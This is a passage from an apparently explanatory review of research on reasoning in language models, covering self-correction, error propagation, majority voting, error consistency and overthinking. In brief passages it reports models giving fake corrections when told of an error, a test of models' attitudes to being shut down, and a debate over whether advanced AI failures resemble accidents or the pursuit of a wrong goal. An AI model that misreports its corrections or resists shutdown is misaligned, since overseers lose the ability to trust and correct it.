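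*Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) likewise found that reflection sometimes corrected an error but could also preserve it or introduce a new one. Smaller models' results varied more from one round of reflection to the next.

### Can training make reflection more corrective?

Kang and colleagues tested whether training on traces with more reflection teaches models to correct themselves. They selected traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of them, cut off at the first through the sixth candidate answer. They then fine-tuned two small models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same.

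Models trained on Qwen3-8B traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on traces with one, although the six-candidate training set contained half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for 0.3. With R1 traces, the gain was 3.8 points, including 1.15 from reflection. The researchers suggest that the longer traces taught the models several ways to approach a problem, but they did not test this explanation.

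Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training stage. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by at most 0.3 points.

They then varied the share of training problems whose traces included a successful correction, from none to all. This made no clear difference. After a wrong candidate, the next one was right about 4–6% of the time, whatever the share.

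Tsui's fine-tuning experiment seems to show the opposite, but it compared a model before and after training on reasoning traces. Kang and colleagues trained all their models on such traces, including those whose traces contained only confirming reflections. Imitating traces may therefore teach a model to start checking its work without making it much better at finding its own errors.

A more direct approach is to reward successful corrections. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) first fine-tuned models on their own critiques, using known answers to select the useful ones, and then used reinforcement learning to reward better reflection. Accuracy and the quality of self-correction both improved, although models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little from the first stage. The method is harder to apply when the answers aren't known.

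The paper also warns that a trained model may become overcautious and try to correct valid steps. Such a model could fix more wrong answers and still lose accuracy by changing right answers to wrong ones. Tests that start only from wrong answers would not detect this.

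## When does exploring alternatives help, and when does it add errors?

Exploring alternatives helps most when a problem has many plausible starting points and the model can recognise which ones have failed. It helps much less once the model has an answer, because a second solution improves the result only if the model can tell which is right. The text of a rejected attempt also stays in the model's input, where it can make later steps worse.

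### Three reasons to branch

The 24 Game, a number puzzle, shows why a model may need to abandon a path. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once. With 3, 3, 8 and 8, an obvious start is 3 × 8 = 24, but there is no way to use the remaining 3 and 8 and still end with 24. A model that starts this way must abandon that step to reach the solution, 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

Suppose each approach to a problem independently has a 20% chance of working. Trying up to five approaches instead of one raises a model's success rate from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if it always recognises whether an approach has worked. If it wrongly rejects a quarter of the approaches that work, the rate falls to 56%.

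A model can also keep several hypotheses open. In a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, it might assume that Bob lives in the second house, then that he lives in the fifth, and follow each assumption until one leads to a contradiction. But it can mistakenly carry a fact derived under one assumption into the other case, where nothing supports it.

Finally, a model can solve the problem again after reaching an answer. If two independent solutions agree, the answer is more credible, but if they disagree, the model still has to choose between them. Suppose each solution is right 80% of the time. Both are right in 64% of cases, and exactly one is right in 32%. A model that picks at random when the solutions disagree is right 64% + 16% = 80% of the time, no better than with one solution. Solutions within a trace are also rarely independent. In the primes example, the alternative method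 removed the same six numbers and so kept 91.

Branching also takes more computation. In *Reasoning Topology Matters*, Huang (2026) compared a single chain with a tree search in which a program repeatedly asks the model to propose and evaluate next steps. The tree search called the model 29 times per problem, while the single chain called it once. With GPT-4o-mini, a single chain still solved 89.5% of a sample of GSM8K word problems, where the next step is usually obvious.

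### Leaving live and dead branches

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model abandons the right branches, using 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning tasks such as stacking blocks. A language model identified what each step did, such as deriving a result or rejecting a hypothesis. A program then arranged the results and hypotheses in a tree and calculated whether each branch could still lead to a correct solution.

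Branching varied greatly by task. Qwen3-8B changed its line of reasoning about every seven steps in the 24 Game and about every 40 in the logic puzzles, and it rarely branched on planning tasks.

When the model left a branch that could still have succeeded, it usually reached the right answer anyway, either by returning or by another route. A wrong answer was about as likely as in traces of equal length without such a switch. The main drawback was lost time, because the model typically spent about 21% of the trace outside the abandoned branch. It lost more time, about 38% of the trace, when it wrongly rejected a branch after a faulty check, and it returned to the rejected branch in only 5% of those cases.

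Continuing after a finished solution was riskier. Depending on the task, between a sixth and a third of failed traces contained a complete, correct solution, but the model kept searching or checking. Most of these traces then ended with a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. However, continuing after a correct solution was much more common in traces that ended correctly, so it usually did no harm.

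Between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, larger models were no less likely to abandon branches that could still lead to a solution. But all the models belong to the Qwen3 family, and premature switches are hard to identify. Of the 44 abandonments on which human reviewers reached a verdict, they confirmed only 14 as premature. The method also works only on tasks where a program can calculate whether a solution is still reachable, which excludes most open-ended reasoning.

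### Is frequent switching a cause of failure?

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for switching between ideas without exploring promising ones far enough. On the 2024 AIME, R1 and an early version of QwQ-32B often changed approach more in wrong answers than in right ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025), which used a threshold of 100 tokens to identify underthinking, found more of it in wrong answers and on harder problems. Problem difficulty may explain both the switching and the wrong answers, as with the shifts in reasoning that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted.

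Counting words such as "alternatively" cannot distinguish premature switches from necessary ones. In Li and colleagues' traces, half the switches marked by such words left branches that were already dead ends. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* proposes making switches less likely during generation, but penalizing these words would also suppress justified changes of approach.

The order of events suggests that some switching is a response to earlier problems in the reasoning. *AbductionBench* (2026) examined traces from eight models on tasks that require an explanation for a set of observations. Around the middle of the trace, incorrect traces contained more branching, backtracking and uncertainty than correct ones. But they had contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, before the model had settled on a hypothesis.

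### The structure of failed traces

A tree can show whether a trace contains many short attempts or one long line of argument, which a count of switches cannot. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed LCoT2Tree, a program that converts traces into trees. They trained a graph neural network on these trees to predict whether the final answer was correct. Patterns of exploration, backtracking and verification were strong predictors across many tasks and models. The predictions also helped select the best of several responses.

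The researchers then identified the links that most influenced the network's predictions and examined 100 wrong responses. They found four recurring patterns:

- many explorations or checks branching from one point
- too many thoughts within a single step
- a long, nearly straight path to a much deeper step
- a jump over several steps without the reasoning between them

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* concludes that both too much and too little branching are strongly associated with errors. The paper trains its network on correct and incorrect responses but counts these patterns only in the incorrect ones, so the counts cannot show how often the same patterns appear in successful reasoning.

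Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used a simpler measure, the share of steps that belong to abandoned branches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a graph and marked these branches. The researchers tested ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 traces per question. They compared traces for the same question to remove differences in difficulty. For all ten models, traces with a smaller share of steps in abandoned branches were more often correct, and this share predicted correctness more consistently than length or the amount of checking did.

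Feng and colleagues generated 64 traces for each problem in the 2025 AIME and chose the one with the smallest share of failed steps. This improved accuracy by roughly 5–13% compared with choosing at random. They call the result causal evidence, but a low share of failed steps can be correlated with correct answers without causing them. A model that happens to start with the right approach will have few failed steps and probably a right answer.

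### How a rejected path affects later steps

A second experiment by Feng and colleagues gives better evidence of cause and effect. They took 80 wrong traces from R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b and cut each off just after a failed branch. The model then continued from three versions of the text: with the failed branch, without it, and with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

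| Model | Failed branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the branch raised accuracy by about 8–14 percentage points, even though the model had already abandoned it. This supports Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that failed attempts within a trace might do the same kind of harm as wrong solutions in a prompt. In three of the four comparisons, replacing the branch with a summary gave most of the benefit of deletion, which suggests that the detailed text of the attempt does more harm than the information that it failed. The exception was the first failed branch in gpt-oss-120b's traces, where the summary helped very little.

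The size of the effect probably does not apply to failed branches in general. The sample contained only traces that ended with wrong answers, so harmful branches were more likely to be included. It left out traces in which a failed attempt ruled out a bad idea and led to a right answer.

Li and colleagues found that a rejected path can also return more directly. The model sometimes derived further results from a hypothesis it had rejected, without stating that it had reopened the question, though in most cases it did abandon the hypothesis. Traces in which the model reused a rejected hypothesis had about 1.4 times the odds of running out of tokens, but lower odds of ending with a wrong answer.

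### Tracing errors back to their roots

*FoE*, short for "Forest of Errors", argues that a model's first solution is usually its best because errors multiply as a trace continues. The researchers had a powerful commercial model mark the errors in each trace. For each error, a language model went back through the earlier errors, starting with the nearest, and scored from 1 to 5 how directly each had caused it. The first to score at least 4 became the error's parent. An error without a parent became the root of a new tree, and a solution's trees form its forest.

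In the primes example, the claim that 91 is prime is a root. The total of 360 is its child, and the conclusion that the total is not prime is its grandchild. An unrelated error would be the root of another tree.

Four experts checked 500 pairs of errors. The language model's decisions about whether one error was the parent of the other matched theirs for 94% of the pairs, about as well as one expert matched the other three. This agreement supports the links between errors but does not test whether the errors were correctly identified.

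The researchers then corrected errors while Qwen3-8B was solving mathematics and science problems. When they corrected a later error but not its parent, the parent produced a new error within 15 steps in 84% of cases. To test the effect of correcting a root, they copied the model's state after a small tree had formed, corrected the root in one copy and let both continue. Trees in the corrected copy ended up with 42% as many errors as those in the uncorrected copy and were about half as deep.

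In the primes example, if someone corrects the total from 360 to 269 but leaves the claim that 91 is prime, the model may use that claim in its next calculation. Correcting the claim removes the source of the wrong total and prevents later errors that would have depended on it. If a trace has several root errors, correcting one leaves the others in place, which may be why hallucinations often persisted after Lu and colleagues corrected the first false claim.

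The table gives *FoE*'s averages for Qwen3-8B, with the first solution before the arrow and later solutions after it.

| Benchmark | Trees per solution | Errors per tree | Depth of tree | "Reproduction rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.9 → 8.1 | 7.1 → 8.4 | 4.9 → 5.7 | 0.084 → 0.126 |
| MATH-500 | 3.9 → 5.6 | 5.6 → 7.7 | 3.2 → 4.4 | 0.047 → 0.102 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 → 2.1 | 2.1 → 3.7 | 1.5 → 2.0 | 0.009 → 0.027 |
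| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 4.2 → 6.1 | 5.1 → 7.6 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.052 → 0.107 |

Later solutions contain more and larger trees on every benchmark, but the error totals are surprisingly high. On MATH-500, a first solution averages 3.9 trees with 5.6 errors each, or about 22 errors, yet Qwen3-8B answers about 96% of these problems correctly. Unless the averages come from unusually poor solutions, most of the marked errors must be harmless or not errors.

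### A model of multiplying errors

*FoE* represents the growth of each tree as a branching process, a mathematical model first used to study the survival of family names. Suppose each error directly causes m others on average. One root then has m children, m² grandchildren and so on, and the expected size of the whole tree, including the root, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m), if m is below 1.

A root error leads to a tree of two errors on average when m is 0.5, and ten when m is 0.9, including the root. If m is 1 or more, the expected number of errors grows without limit unless the trace ends. Small changes in m therefore have the most effect when m is close to 1.

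The researchers calculated the reproduction rate in the table by dividing each error's number of children by its "lifespan", measured in layers of the tree, and averaging the results, so it is not the same as m. If m were 0.084, the average tree would contain only about 1.1 errors, not 7.1.

Tree sizes give a more direct measure of the average number of children per error. In a tree of N errors, every error except the root is the child of another error, so the average is (N − 1) / N. For AIME 2025, this is about 0.86 in first solutions and 0.88 in later ones, a much smaller increase than the 50% increase in the reproduction rate. These figures cannot show whether errors would die out in a longer trace, because the average is below 1 in any finite tree.

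The paper uses this model to argue that later solutions are riskier. It first adds up the expected sizes of all trees that start during a solution. It then assumes that each error has at most a probability κ of affecting the answer, which gives

P(wrong answer) ≤ κ × (expected number of errors).

This upper limit is higher for later solutions if they start more trees, their errors multiply faster, and they are at least as long as the first. But a higher limit does not necessarily mean a higher error rate. If the limits were 30% for the first solution and 50% for a later one, the actual rates could still be 20% and 10%. The assumption about length is also doubtful, since Kang and colleagues found that everything after the first candidate answer took up less than half of the tokens.

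### Do later solutions spoil right answers?

*FoE* compares first and later solutions by sorting cases according to whether each solution was correct. Its table leaves out cases in which both were correct, and each row's percentages add up to 100 without them. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before it and gives the share of wrong first solutions that a later solution corrected.

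| Benchmark and model | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025: R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 18.3 | 77.4 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| AIME 2025: R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 16.7 | 76.9 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| AIME 2025: Qwen3-8B | 15.5 | 79.1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| AIME 2025: Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 79.9 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| AIME 2025: R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 18.8 | 75.4 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
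| GPQA-Diamond: R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 16.0 | 81.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond: R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 15.3 | 81.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond: Qwen3-8B | 14.4 | 82.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond: Qwen3-32B | 14.1 | 82.8 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond: R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 21.2 | 77.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Later solutions rarely corrected a wrong first one. The table can't show the rate at which right first solutions were followed by wrong ones, because it omits cases where both were right. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, 13 of every 100 listed cases went from right to wrong. If both solutions were right in another 87 cases, the rate would be 13 of 100 right first solutions, or 13%. If both were right in another 387 cases, it would be 13 of 400, or about 3%.

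The paper's text misreports some of these numbers. It gives 75.4–82.8% as the share of later solutions that stay wrong when the first is wrong, but those are percentages of all listed cases. Among cases with a wrong first solution, the share is about 92–99%. The text also gives 18.8% as the highest rate at which a right first solution is followed by a wrong one, although the table and the introduction give 21.2%. Finally, it says that repairs succeed at most 2.0–7.1% of the time and never occur for many combinations of model and benchmark, but the table's rates go as low as 0.9% and none is zero.

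These results seem to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that text after the first answer slightly improves accuracy. Part of the difference arises because *FoE* leaves out some cases, which makes the losses look larger than they are as a share of all problems. The benchmarks also differ, and Kang and colleagues' results on the 2024 AIME were mixed. Finally, *FoE* evaluates the later solutions in its table, whereas Kang and colleagues evaluated the final answer, and a model can write a wrong second solution but still return to its first answer.

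*FoE* also took solutions that were already correct, cut them off at points between 10% and 80% of their length, and had Qwen3-8B finish each one 100 times. The new endings were wrong less than 1% of the time for first solutions, about 15% for second, 22% for third and 18% for fourth. However, each average covers only problems for which the model wrote that many solutions. A model may write a third or fourth solution mainly when a problem is difficult, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a solution's position.

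### Uncertainty and declining reflection

New trees of errors tend to start where the model is uncertain and its uncertainty fluctuates. *FoE* measures uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over every possible next token, where p is the token's probability. At each step, it calculates the mean and variance of entropy over the last 15 steps and counts values in the top quarter as high. The table gives the percentage of steps that started a new tree.

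| Mean entropy | Variance of entropy | First solution | Later solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| High | Low | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Low | High | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| High | High | 18.7 | 26.4 |

High entropy alone may only mean that several good continuations exist, and high variance alone may mark a normal change of topic, but together they are a much stronger warning. The percentages are probably not per-token rates, because even 1.4% would mean 14 new trees in 1,000 tokens, while first solutions on AIME 2025 contained only about seven trees in total. The contrast between the rows is therefore more informative than the individual rates.

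Later solutions also contained fewer and less thorough reflections. For Qwen3-8B, the number of reflections fell by 62.5% between the first and last solutions. "Completeness", which measures how many useful corrective actions a reflection includes, fell by 68.2%. "Depth", which measures how far it follows a correction path written by a stronger model, fell by 82.1%.

The researchers told the model that an early step was wrong. When they did this during the first solution, the model's most common response was a real correction. During later solutions, real corrections fell to about 5%, while fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%. But the errors were always in the first fifth of the trace, so later prompts were also further from the error. This distance may explain the decline as much as the start of a new solution does.

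### Improving the first solution and stopping early

The researchers combined these findings in a method called RED, for "Refine First and Discard Subs", where "Subs" are the subsequent solutions. No extra training is needed. The refining part acts when both the variance of entropy and the entropy of the next token are high. A program adds "No, I made a mistake." to a copy of the text and calculates the next-token probabilities for both versions. It then adjusts the original probabilities:

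log P_new = log P − α log P_mistake,

where α sets the strength of the adjustment. This makes tokens that are likely after the added sentence less likely in the real trace. The researchers assume that such tokens lead towards errors, although an admission of a mistake could just as well introduce a correction.

The second part decides when to stop. Every two steps, the program prompts the model for the final answer in four different wordings and samples 12 replies to each. It stops the trace if the same answer is the most common for all four wordings and makes up at least 60% of the replies to each.

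*FoE* reports that RED raised accuracy by 0.3–5.6 percentage points and reduced token use by 37.7–70.4% across six models and five benchmarks. The abstract's "up to 19.0%" is a relative gain, from 28.9% to 34.4% on AIME 2025. The largest gain in points was on AIME 2024, where Qwen3-8B improved from 70.0% to 75.6%, or five more correct answers in 90 attempts. With early stopping disabled, the extra calculations added 4.6% to running time, much less than early stopping usually saved.

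A test of the two parts shows where the benefits come from. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Version | 2024 AIME accuracy (%) | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.0 | 11,125 | 95.9 | 4,486 |
| Early stopping only | 70.1 | 6,907 | 96.0 | 2,529 |
| Refining only | 73.8 | 9,127 | 96.5 | 3,611 |
| Both | 75.6 | 5,583 | 97.0 | 2,301 |

Early stopping accounts for most of the token savings, and it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points for any of the seven models in this test on any of the five benchmarks. If later solutions did as much harm as the paper suggests, discarding them should have raised accuracy more.

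Some of the AIME results are suspect, however. The competition has 30 problems, and the paper reports averages over three runs, so each right answer adds about 1.1 percentage points to the average. Scores of 70.1% and 73.8% are therefore impossible. These rows either come from a different number of runs or contain mistakes.

Kang and colleagues lost accuracy when they stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, but RED stops only once repeated questions produce a consistent answer. In *FoE*'s tests on other mathematics and science problems, this stopping rule alone ended 62% of traces early and let the rest continue. Only 0.2% of the traces it ended stopped at a wrong answer. Further attempts may therefore be worth the extra computation while the model's answer is still changing, and mostly wasteful once it has settled.

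## Do longer chains give less consistent answers?

When a model happens to write more than usual about a question, its errors vary more from run to run. But when users give the same model a larger thinking budget, its accuracy usually rises and its errors tend to become slightly more consistent. Length alone is therefore a poor explanation for inconsistent answers. Part of the link is probably that models write more when they are already having trouble with a question.

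### Voting among repeated answers

Run-to-run variation can be useful. *Self-consistency*, or majority voting, samples several chains for the same question and takes the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) sampled 40 chains per question and found gains in arithmetic for all four language models it tested. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K by as much as 17.9 percentage points. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute this gain to different chains failing in different places.

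Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five independent chains has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least three chains are, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If each chain is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%. With 15 chains, the two figures become 79% and 21%. Voting makes the model's most common answer to a question more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is correct.

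When a question has many possible answers, the right one only has to be the most common to win a vote. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer will usually win a vote over many samples when the errors are scattered over dozens of different numbers, but will usually lose when the errors are all the same number.

Average accuracy can rise despite these losses. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 answers to each question from two small non-reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered its expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while its expected accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. Accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 points, which outweighed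 many smaller losses.

Strong agreement between samples did not reliably indicate a correct answer either. Among the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models score not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so a stronger model should get fewer questions wrong.

### When the chains share an error

The calculation for five chains assumed that they were independent. Suppose instead that on half of the questions all five chains follow the same reasoning to the same answer. The majority is then right 64% of the time, halfway between 60% and 68%. If the chains always agree, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as for a single chain.

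Voting across different models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models may account for part of the vote's lower score, but independent errors would have reduced it much less.

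Thinking seems to make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which keeps the parameters and training the same. Each model answered every problem eight times. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

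where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular answer a. If six attempts are wrong, four of them giving 360 and two giving 355, C is (12 + 2) / 30, or 47%. The table gives the average for each benchmark in per cent, with thinking off before the arrow and on after it.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 38 → 51 | 30 → 49 |
| AIME | 14 → 26 | 10 → 19 |
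| AMC (competition mathematics) | 22 → 25 | 16 → 59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 65 → 77 | 61 → 74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option questions) | 60 → 75 | 59 → 77 |

The figure rose in all ten comparisons. A model makes fewer errors with thinking on, so the two modes fail on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The figure still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

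This should make voting less effective, but thinking also leaves fewer problems for voting to correct. The average share of problems that most attempts got wrong fell from 36.9% to 13.6% with thinking. On MATH-500, voting among eight answers removed about a quarter of the remaining errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A vote can give more weight to chains that seem more confident. Suppose three chains answer "yes" with confidence scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, while two answer "no" with scores of 0.8 and 0.9. "Yes" wins a plain vote by three to two, but "no" wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 1.4. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) combines such weights with a filter that can keep only the most confident 10% of chains.

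Althoubi tested seven weighting methods with eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all. None beat a plain majority vote after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. Even if the plain vote had been wrong every time they differed, weighting would have added less than one percentage point. The tests used only eight answers per problem, so the results are weak evidence about a filter that keeps the best tenth of several hundred chains.

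Bahuguna's measurements suggest one reason weighting adds so little. When a sample from Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave its chosen option at least 700 million times the probability of the next-best one. Within a single question, very confident samples were no more likely to be right than the others. The preceding text may have settled the choice before the model writes the letter of its answer, so the probability of that letter is a poor guide to whether the reasoning was sound.

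### Variation and systematic error

Voting can remove errors that vary between runs, but not errors that recur in most of them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which came from a research fellowship at Anthropic, measures how much of a model's error is of each kind.

One version of their measure works as follows. For a multiple-choice question, write the right answer as a list with 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and write each run's answer in the same way. The average over all runs is the model's typical answer. Bias² is the squared distance from the typical answer to the right one, and variance is the average squared distance from individual runs to the typical answer. Together they make up the total error, and

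error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

In these invented examples, the right option is A.

| Answers over many runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is the most accurate and also has the highest error-incoherence. Error-incoherence describes the make-up of a model's errors, so it doesn't measure how stable the model's answers are. For a single question with two possible answers, it equals the model's accuracy.

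Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on probabilities, and found similar patterns with both formulas. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about the models' own attitudes to things like being shut down. They collected at least 30 responses to most questions. On the science and general-knowledge tests, the example questions in the prompt also varied, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt.

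Error-incoherence was higher on questions that drew longer reasoning, and on software tasks that took more actions. To reduce the influence of difficulty, the researchers also split the responses to each question at their median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Larger reasoning budgets, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This fits Althoubi's finding that thinking makes wrong answers more alike.

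Model size had no uniform effect on consistency. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed about the same or fell, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a step-by-step optimisation procedure. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

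Averaging several answers worked as theory predicts. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

### Objections and replies

The paper also suggests that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objects in the post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* that the experiments cannot support such a forecast. RobertM also points out that a model with almost no error can count as highly "incoherent" if most of that error is variance, and that consistency stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments.

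In the comments, Hägele and colleagues accepted that they had overstated some claims and that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion. They revised their summary to describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent. They still defend the measure as a way to predict what kinds of error powerful systems will make, and regard the link between incoherence and reasoning length as their most robust result.

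*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* challenges that link too. For many questions, a short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a longer one can make a plausible case for several. Longer responses would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The split at the median cannot rule this out, because the researchers did not choose which responses would be long. If something goes wrong during a run, that could also make the response both longer and less predictable.

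### Does extra length cause errors?

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that naturally longer outputs from a distilled R1 model were less accurate, and that traces with an explicit reconsideration were 12% less accurate than those without. The paper treats this as further evidence of overthinking, in which continued reasoning does harm. But it also says that models write more when they are uncertain, which could explain the same pattern. If a model used 2,000 tokens on each easy question and got 90% right, but used 10,000 on each hard one and got 40% right, accuracy would fall with length even if the length of a trace had no effect on its answer.

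*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared responses to the same question, which holds difficulty constant, and found that shorter chains were more often right and usually involved less backtracking. The paper proposes running several chains at once, stopping when the first few finish, and taking a majority vote among those. Voting among the first three beat an ordinary majority vote at every compute budget in the study. The method can work whether length causes errors or is only a sign that a chain has run into trouble.

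To separate these explanations, researchers have to set the length themselves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models different reasoning budgets, and separately ranked five unconstrained responses to each question by length. They designed tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to lower accuracy. In one question, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its budget grew. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed much less.

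In another task, models predicted students' grades from details of their lives. When it reasoned for longer, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of real students and their grades to the prompt largely corrected this.

On logic puzzles, larger reasoning budgets gave mixed results, and some models improved. When length was unconstrained, however, longer responses were less accurate for most models. In these longer responses, models often tested hypotheses excessively, especially when trying to resolve a contradiction. A contradiction can lengthen a trace and also be a sign of an earlier error, so the unconstrained results probably exaggerate the harm done by length. Gema and colleagues found no such harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

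### Cutting one trace at many points

In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 92,448 reasoning traces from six open-weight models on mathematics, science and programming problems. To vary length without changing the reasoning itself, they cut each trace at many points and sampled 16 final answers from each point. Average accuracy rose from 36% with no thinking to 72% with the full trace.

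On average, 64.3% of a trace's thinking tokens came after the point where accuracy first reached its highest level, and accuracy at the end of the trace was 9.03 points lower than at that point.

The 9-point loss is probably an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate true accuracy. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at every position in a trace, and researchers sampled 16 answers at each of 32 positions, the highest score would average about 75%. That would look like a 25-point loss by the end, even though accuracy had not changed. Guan and colleagues' checks show this effect. The estimated loss was 11.07 points with four answers per position and 9.03 with 16, and it would probably shrink further with more.

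In another calculation, they chose the best token limit for each question after seeing the results, and applied it to all 16 traces for that question. Accuracy rose to about 76%, only four points above full thinking. Each choice rests on up to 256 answers, so luck plays a smaller part, though it still inflates the result. Stopping at a good moment could save many tokens, but thinking too long seems to lower accuracy only modestly on these problems.

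### Is there a best length?

A simple calculation shows why accuracy might rise with length and then fall. Suppose a task consists of 24 small operations and a language model can combine several in one step. A step that combines m operations has an error risk of 0.1% × m², plus a fixed 0.4% for writing the step. With four steps of six operations, the risks add up to 16%. With 12 steps of two, they add up to about 10%, and with 24 single-operation steps they rise to 12%. For a more capable model, with a risk of 0.025% × m² plus the same 0.4%, the best number of steps falls from 12 to six.

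These numbers are invented, but experiments and theory show a similar pattern. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that accuracy peaks at a "critical length" across a variety of models and reasoning tasks. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an optimal length that is shorter for more capable models. The best length also depends on the problem, so no single limit suits a whole benchmark. On the hardest AIME problems, the paper found no clear optimum.

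### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less, although they had not reached their token limit.

Critics objected to the test conditions. The models had to list every move, and a tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With 15 disks, that is 32,767 moves, too many to fit within the output limit. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. But the output limit cannot explain every failure, because accuracy on the Towers of Hanoi collapsed at smaller sizes, where the full list would have fit.

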